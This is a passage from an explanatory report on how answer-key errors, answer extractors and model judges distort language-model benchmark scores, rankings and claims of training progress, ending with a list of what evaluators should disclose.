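Dividing a model's gain on all questions by its gain on the changed ones gives the share of questions that changed. This share is 7.8/29.9, or 26%, for Gemini and almost the same for four of the other models. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the problem or the answer serious enough to repair. The same arithmetic implies that the revised set still includes the uncertain questions, so its scores may still be too low.

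The repairs didn't reverse the order of any two models, but they narrowed some gaps. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek, for example, shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8.

After the repairs, the changed questions were also much easier than the rest. Grok scored 43% on them and about 24% on the others. The original filter may explain this, because an easy question could get past it if the key was wrong. The repair process may also have contributed. It used the models' answers as evidence, so it was more likely to catch a wrong key when the models disagreed with it than when they happened to match it. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but may not remove it.

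Some corrections to the key are clear improvements. One question describes complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer for the location of the damage was the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, and the revised answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips can produce small numerical differences between the two runs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but a model that accounts for those differences would now be marked wrong.

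### The highest score a faulty key allows

If a share *w* of the reference answers is wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 1 − *w*. If experts were right about all of the 15.4% of answers they disputed in Humanity's Last Exam, such a model would score 84.6%. On the chemistry and biology questions, FutureHouse's estimate would put its score at about 71%. If the grader also rejected 5% of the answers that match a correct reference answer, the 84.6% would fall to 80.4%.

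A faulty key also lowers weaker models' scores, but by fewer points, because they would have got many of those questions wrong anyway. As models improve, errors in the key account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong throughout the benchmark, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores about 42%, and the key accounts for only 8 of its 58 points of apparent error, compared with all of the apparent error for a perfect model.

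This also suggests a way to look for wrong keys that takes little expert time. The evaluator can list the questions on which several strong models give the same answer but the key differs, and have an expert check those first. The models may all have made the same mistake, so their agreement isn't enough to change the key. The list will also miss any wrong key that the models match, perhaps because it was in their training data. A score well above the ceiling would suggest that the models are matching wrong keys, or that the evaluator overestimated how many keys are wrong.

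## Comparing models and claims of progress

People usually use benchmark scores to compare two models, or one model before and after training. Grading errors distort this comparison when they change the two scores by different amounts. This happens often, because models differ in how they write their answers and training can change how a model writes them.

### When grading errors reverse an order

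A grader can rank the worse of two models higher by rejecting more of the better model's correct answers, as in the example at the start of this report. The larger the gap between the models, the more uneven the rejections have to be. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers from either model, but rejects 10% of model A's correct answers and 1% of model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
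| True accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Points from correct answers accepted | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| Points from wrong answers accepted | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Score | 72.4% | 75.7% |

*Invented numbers.*

Model A is 4 points more accurate than model B but scores 3.3 points lower. If the grader's error rates on B's answers stay the same, B outscores A once the grader rejects more than about 5.9% of A's correct answers.

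As a rough rule, the order flips when the better model's false rejection rate exceeds the other's by more than the true gap divided by the better model's accuracy. Here that is 4/80, or 5 percentage points. With the better model still at 80%, a 1-point gap would flip with a difference of about 1.3 points, and a 20-point gap with a difference of 25 points. A bad extractor can produce even the larger difference. In the tests of rule-based scoring described earlier, unreadable replies lowered Llama 3 70B's score by 29 points and Llama 3 8B's by less than 1.

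### Paired comparisons

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose that on a 500-question benchmark, only model A is right on 30 questions and only model B is right on 18. On the other 452, both are right or both are wrong, so A leads by 12 questions, or 2.4 percentage points.

A paired test uses only the 48 questions on which the verdicts differ. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favor A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would happen about 11% of the time. The lead could therefore be luck.

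Pairing two models' results on each question makes the comparison more precise because both models face the same easy and hard questions. If both score about 80%, the margin of error for the difference between them is 5.0 points when the scores are treated as independent and 2.7 points when they are paired.

But the test assumes that the grader marked every answer correctly. Suppose a person reads the 30 questions that only A seemed to get right, and finds that B's answer was also correct on 10 of them but the grader rejected its format. A alone is then right on 20 questions and B alone on 18, so the lead falls to 0.4 points. To be fair to A, the person should also read the 18 questions that only B seemed to get right.

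Adding questions makes this problem worse. With 5,000 questions, the same grader would mark only A correct on about 300 and only B correct on about 180. A's lead of 2.4 points would then be highly statistically significant, even though most of it came from the grader.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a bias of this kind in a study that compared prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received a follow-up prompt that either asked them to reconsider or put some pressure on them. An automatic grader combining rules with a model judge marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim.

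On 300 matched cases, the automatic grader marked such claims 9.3 points more often after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after the neutral one. When a separate language model labelled the same replies, the difference was 2.3 points, which could be chance. The grader therefore overstated the difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), even though both prompts went to the same models about the same items. No person labelled the replies, so the 2.3-point figure may also be wrong, but a third model's labels gave the same figure.

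For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried to correct the automatic result using each prompt's own error rates, measured on 48 labelled replies per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the 300 matched cases directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Evaluators who can obtain labels may therefore do better to label the cases being compared than to use the labels to estimate error rates.

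### Whether graders change the order or only the level

In practice, changing the grader often moves all the scores a long way and the ranking only a little. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, tested this on tasks in which a model can question a judge before it gives its final answer. In one task, the model writes code to rebuild a web page that it can't see. It starts from a vague description, asks yes-or-no questions, and gets a score for how closely its page matches the original. These are four models' scores with two of the judges:

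| Model | Qwen-VL-Max as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 58.06 | 42.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.22 | 31.28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.50 | 30.84 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.64 | 30.40 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gaps are very different. GPT-5 mini's lead over Grok grows from 0.8 points to 10.9, while Grok's lead over Qwen3-Max shrinks from 4.6 to 0.9, so which of the two leads looks large depends on the judge. Changing the judge also changed the model that wrote the descriptions, so part of the drop may come from a harder task.

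On 52 hard mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge, well ahead of the other two models. DeepSeek ranged from 34.6% to 48.1% and Kimi K2 from 32.7% to 38.5%. The ranges for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 overlap, so either could come out ahead of the other if different judges graded them.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, simulated the effect of grading errors. It estimated how often its model judge was wrong on each type of criterion, changed verdicts at random at those rates, and recalculated the ranking 500 times. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 came first and second every time, and only the models in third to fifth place, whose scores were close, swapped places.

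This shows that random errors are unlikely to change the top of that ranking. But the simulation used the same error rates for every model and treated errors as independent, so it could not have detected a judge that was harsher on one model's way of writing. When Ballon and colleagues regraded actual responses to Omni-MATH, the judges did differ in this way, and the top model changed.

The choice of grader can also make models look less consistent than they are. Earlier studies found that rewording a prompt could change how models ranked, which many researchers took as a weakness of the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that crude scoring causes much of this effect. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and scored the results in two ways.

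Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two prompts rank the models. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of prompts.

| Benchmark | Models | Simple scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
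| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the first three benchmarks, which are multiple choice, the simple method compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. On MATH, it used a rule-based checker that can recognise equivalent expressions, and the judge made no difference. A good rule-based checker therefore seems to be enough for stable rankings.

The multiple-choice results don't fully isolate the effect of the grader, because the judge graded the model's written answer while the simple method used only probabilities. Prompt wording also still had some effect. When people checked the answers, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions they read, but on only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Many of these differences in verdict must cancel out in the average score. Four models with similar abilities can still change rank, which may be why the correlation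 on GPQA-Diamond was only 0.50 even with the judge.

Small leads are often unreliable even if the grading is perfect. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 public leaderboards and found that on 12 of them, the data could not separate the top model from at least one other. The top score also tends to be too high, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. On 7 of the leaderboards, correcting for this lowered the top score by more than 1 point.

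### Scores from different laboratories

In the comparisons so far, both models had the same grader. When two laboratories publish their own scores, the grader may differ, along with most of the other choices described in this report. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four popular evaluation programs test models on GPQA-Diamond. Each program used a different prompt. Two asked for a last line of the form "Answer: C", one asked for the option letter without saying where to put it, and one didn't specify a form. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, ranged from 0 to 1.

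Differences in prompt and temperature matter little on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss model and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread could be due to chance. Developers' published scores on the benchmark also match those from independent runs.

Comparisons are much harder on benchmarks where the model acts as an agent with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Laboratories also don't always run the same problems. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have solved anywhere from 67% to 71% of the full set.

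For open models, Epoch AI found that the largest score differences came from the choice of hosting company. Some providers returned empty or incomplete replies, and some had lower length limits than they advertised. One never received the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss scored the same at low, medium and high. These problems affected newly released models most, and those are the models people most want to compare.

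A model's score can depend on the evaluation program, even when the hardware and settings are the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran two models on the AIME 2024 problems with two evaluation programs. The first model scored 26.6% with both programs. The second scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, so the gap between the models grew from 4.4 to 8.9 percentage points.

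Readers comparing models should prefer scores from a single evaluator who tested every model in the same way. This removes many accidental differences in testing, though one prompt or scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

### When training teaches the format

Claims about a training method depend on comparing a model before and after training. Many of these methods use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of replies that pass more likely. A reply passes only if the program can find the answer in it, so the training teaches the model to use the expected format as well as to solve the problems. If the benchmark expects the same format, the model's score can rise even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

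Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how large this effect can be. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the study, answered a question about average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it put the same letter in a box. Lyu saved both versions' replies to 500 ARC-Challenge questions and applied several extractors to them, most copied from public evaluation code.

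| Where the extractor looks | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in the last box | +30.6 points |
| In a box or in an explicit statement of the answer (Lyu's own) | +9.8 points |
| In a box, then for letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 points |
| On a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Lyu's own extractor probably overstates the gain because it missed some of the untrained model's answers, such as an option copied out in full on its own line.

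Lyu then compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. Where the public extractors showed a clear gain, it averaged 22.5 points, compared with 4.0 points when Lyu's extractor was used on the same replies, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format. When language models read the replies instead, the share from the format was 77%.

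The 82% figure doesn't measure how much of any published gain came from the answer format, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied extractors designed for mathematics to multiple-choice tests, where their makers don't use them. The share also depends on the model. It was almost zero for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, because the base model already put its answers in the box when asked.

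### One training run, three results

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* shows the same problem on a mathematics benchmark. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) is a blog post from May about Qwen3 models and CRISP, a method that trains a model to reason more briefly. CRISP cut Qwen3-8B's typical MATH-500 reply from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The post applies three graders to the replies from before and after training:

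| Grader | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Change | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an "Answer:" line, compares strings | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 | 35.05% | 84.17% | +49.12 |
| Reads an "Answer:" line or a box, compares strings | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 | 71.73% | 84.55% | +12.82 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 | 94.53% | 91.00% | −3.53 |

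The same CRISP training looks like a large improvement, a moderate one or a small loss, depending on the grader. The prompt required a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned to put its answers in a box and often left that line out. After CRISP, it usually included the line. It also used simpler notation, such as 1/2 instead of a LaTeX fraction, which made its answers easier to match as strings.

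Even the small loss appears to come from the grader. Math-Verify could not parse some answers on the "Answer:" line, such as names, option letters and sets written without LaTeX. The post adds a second pass that puts those answers in a box and checks them again, which raises the 8B model's score after training to 96.2%. Before training, the second pass adds at most 0.73 points, which would put the score between 96.4% and 97.1%. For the 14B model, the loss becomes a gain of 1 or 2 points. But the second pass accepts a reply if either reading matches the key, so a model that gave two different answers could get credit if only one was correct.

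The post recommends using the same grader for both versions of a model. This is necessary but not enough, since each row of the table already uses one grader for both versions and the results still differ between rows. The grader also has to read both versions' answer formats equally well.

### Weak baselines

An understated starting score makes any later improvement look larger. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several published models with the same software, enough tokens for long reasoning, and an answer checker that recognises equivalent expressions. They ran the AIME problems ten times because there are only 30 and scores from single runs varied widely.

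| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

*Each starting model is followed by models that others trained from it. The last row is the Qwen team's own trained version.*

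The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Oat-Zero scored much higher than its starting model on MATH-500, but still lower than the Qwen team's own version. It also improved on AIME 2024 but not on the newer AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert's group takes as a sign of overfitting to the older test.

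In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers, comparing the scores reported for models before reinforcement learning with official or standardised results. Most of the papers had reported scores that were clearly too low. The essay lists several likely causes, including answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and length limits. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's official or standardised result.

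The best-known of these papers reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%. The gain would be only about 6 points if measured from the 64.3% starting score that Hochlehnert and colleagues found.

But that calculation takes the score before training from one set-up and the score after training from another. A better prompt and extractor might have raised both scores, leaving much of the gain intact. Settling this would require regrading both models' replies in the same way, which is why the essay recommends that authors release their models and outputs.

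The chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, can also lower a baseline score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models scored substantially lower with the official template than without it. Training mostly brought the scores back to the level the base models had reached without the template.

Format is only one possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open and describe several others, including that the model may have already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%, and random rewards did little for Llama models.

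### Evidence that some gains are real

Researchers have tried to separate gains from better formatting from other gains by rewarding a model for format alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that this improved MATH-500 performance by about 29%. It also found that, with ordinary rewards, accuracy kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off, so the model was probably learning something besides format. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding a model for being confident in its answers generally worked better than rewarding it for format alone.

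Another approach is to separate formatting errors from reasoning errors. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a model in four ways and raised its MATH-500 score from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. Before training, only 1.8% of replies had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, so fixing these could account for at most 1.8 points of the 6 to 9 point gain. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of replies to between 19.6% and 21.6%.

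How much of a score gain is likely to come from format depends on how many of the model's replies the grader could already read. If it could read almost all of them, better formatting can add little to the score. If half were unreadable, a large gain is weak evidence of better reasoning until someone checks the unreadable replies.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest real improvement that is consistent with the scores:

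real improvement ≥ score after training − (score before training / share of readable replies before training)

Suppose a model scores 60% before training, when the answer extractor can read 80% of its replies, and scores 85% afterwards. Before training, it was right in 60/80, or 75%, of the readable replies. Its score rose by 25 points, but its accuracy on readable replies is only guaranteed to have risen by 10.

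The formula assumes that the unreadable replies were no more likely to be correct than the readable ones, and that the grader doesn't accept wrong answers. The first assumption is plausible when replies are unreadable because they hit the length limit. It may fail if a model skips the box on easy questions, where it tends to write short solutions.

### Should following the format count?

Some evaluators treat the format as part of the task. Software that has to read the answer can't use a correct result in the wrong place, and users want models to follow explicit instructions. In the poker game that Yue and colleagues use, a model that twice gives an invalid move automatically folds its hand. A model that plays well but can't state its moves in the required format would lose money, as it would in a real system that needed that format.

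Others object that a score for mathematical reasoning shouldn't depend on a convention unrelated to mathematics. Models can learn such a convention with little training, and an evaluator can often avoid the problem by changing a few lines of code. The objection is strongest for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. *Position* (2025), a paper about testing base models, argues that researchers should re-examine conclusions about reasoning that rest on these models' replies.

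Leaving out an "Answer:" line or a box is a mistake, though not a mathematical one, only if the prompt clearly asked for it. One of the extractors in Lyu's study looks for an "Answer:" line that the prompts didn't request. In most of the comparisons it gave the trained models exactly 0%, which measures neither their reasoning nor their ability to follow instructions.

An evaluator can avoid choosing between strict and lenient grading by publishing both scores. The strict score counts answers that are right and in the requested form, and the lenient score counts every right answer the grader can find. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training on GSM8K raised a model's strict score on MATH-500 by 13 points and its lenient score by 3, so most of the strict gain came from formatting. All 13 points might matter to a developer who needs output that software can read,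 but only the 3-point gain can support a claim of better reasoning.

Both scores should use the same rule for comparing answers, so that they differ only in the answer format they require. The table for Qwen3 doesn't quite do this, since its strictest grader also compares strings and can reject a correct answer even when it is on the right line. The evaluator should name the main score before the test to avoid the temptation to report whichever looks better.

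### What to disclose

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recently drafted a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments on the first draft until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, from Princeton, argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective from the start, because accuracy is not enough.

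A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how a more detailed statistical model can often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely.

NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026. Its members include institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it leaves open what a gap between two scores means (NAAIMES, 2026).

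Xin asks authors to name the answer checker they used and give its version, its extraction settings and the software it runs on, because two configurations of the same library can grade the same answer differently. Lyu asks them to report how often the extractor finds an answer in the untrained model's replies, and to score the same replies with a second extractor. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times and reporting the spread of scores as well as the average.

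Together with the problems described above, these proposals suggest that a report comparing models should include:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions scored and the reason for leaving any out;
- the full prompt, including any system message, chat template and worked examples;
- the sampling settings, reasoning effort, length limit and number of runs;
- the provider of the model and, for agents, the scaffold;
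- the extractor and the checker or judge, with their versions, settings and prompts;
- the share of each model's replies that were unreadable, incomplete or lost to technical errors, and how these counted;
- the grader's error rates for each model, with the number of replies that people labelled;
- the number of questions that each model alone got right.

An evaluator who can publish only one thing besides the score should publish the full set of replies. Anyone can then regrade them and read the questions on which two models differ. Lyu did all the scoring on a laptop after the replies had been generated. If a benchmark's questions must stay secret, the evaluator can keep the replies private and regrade them when someone finds a fault in the grader.
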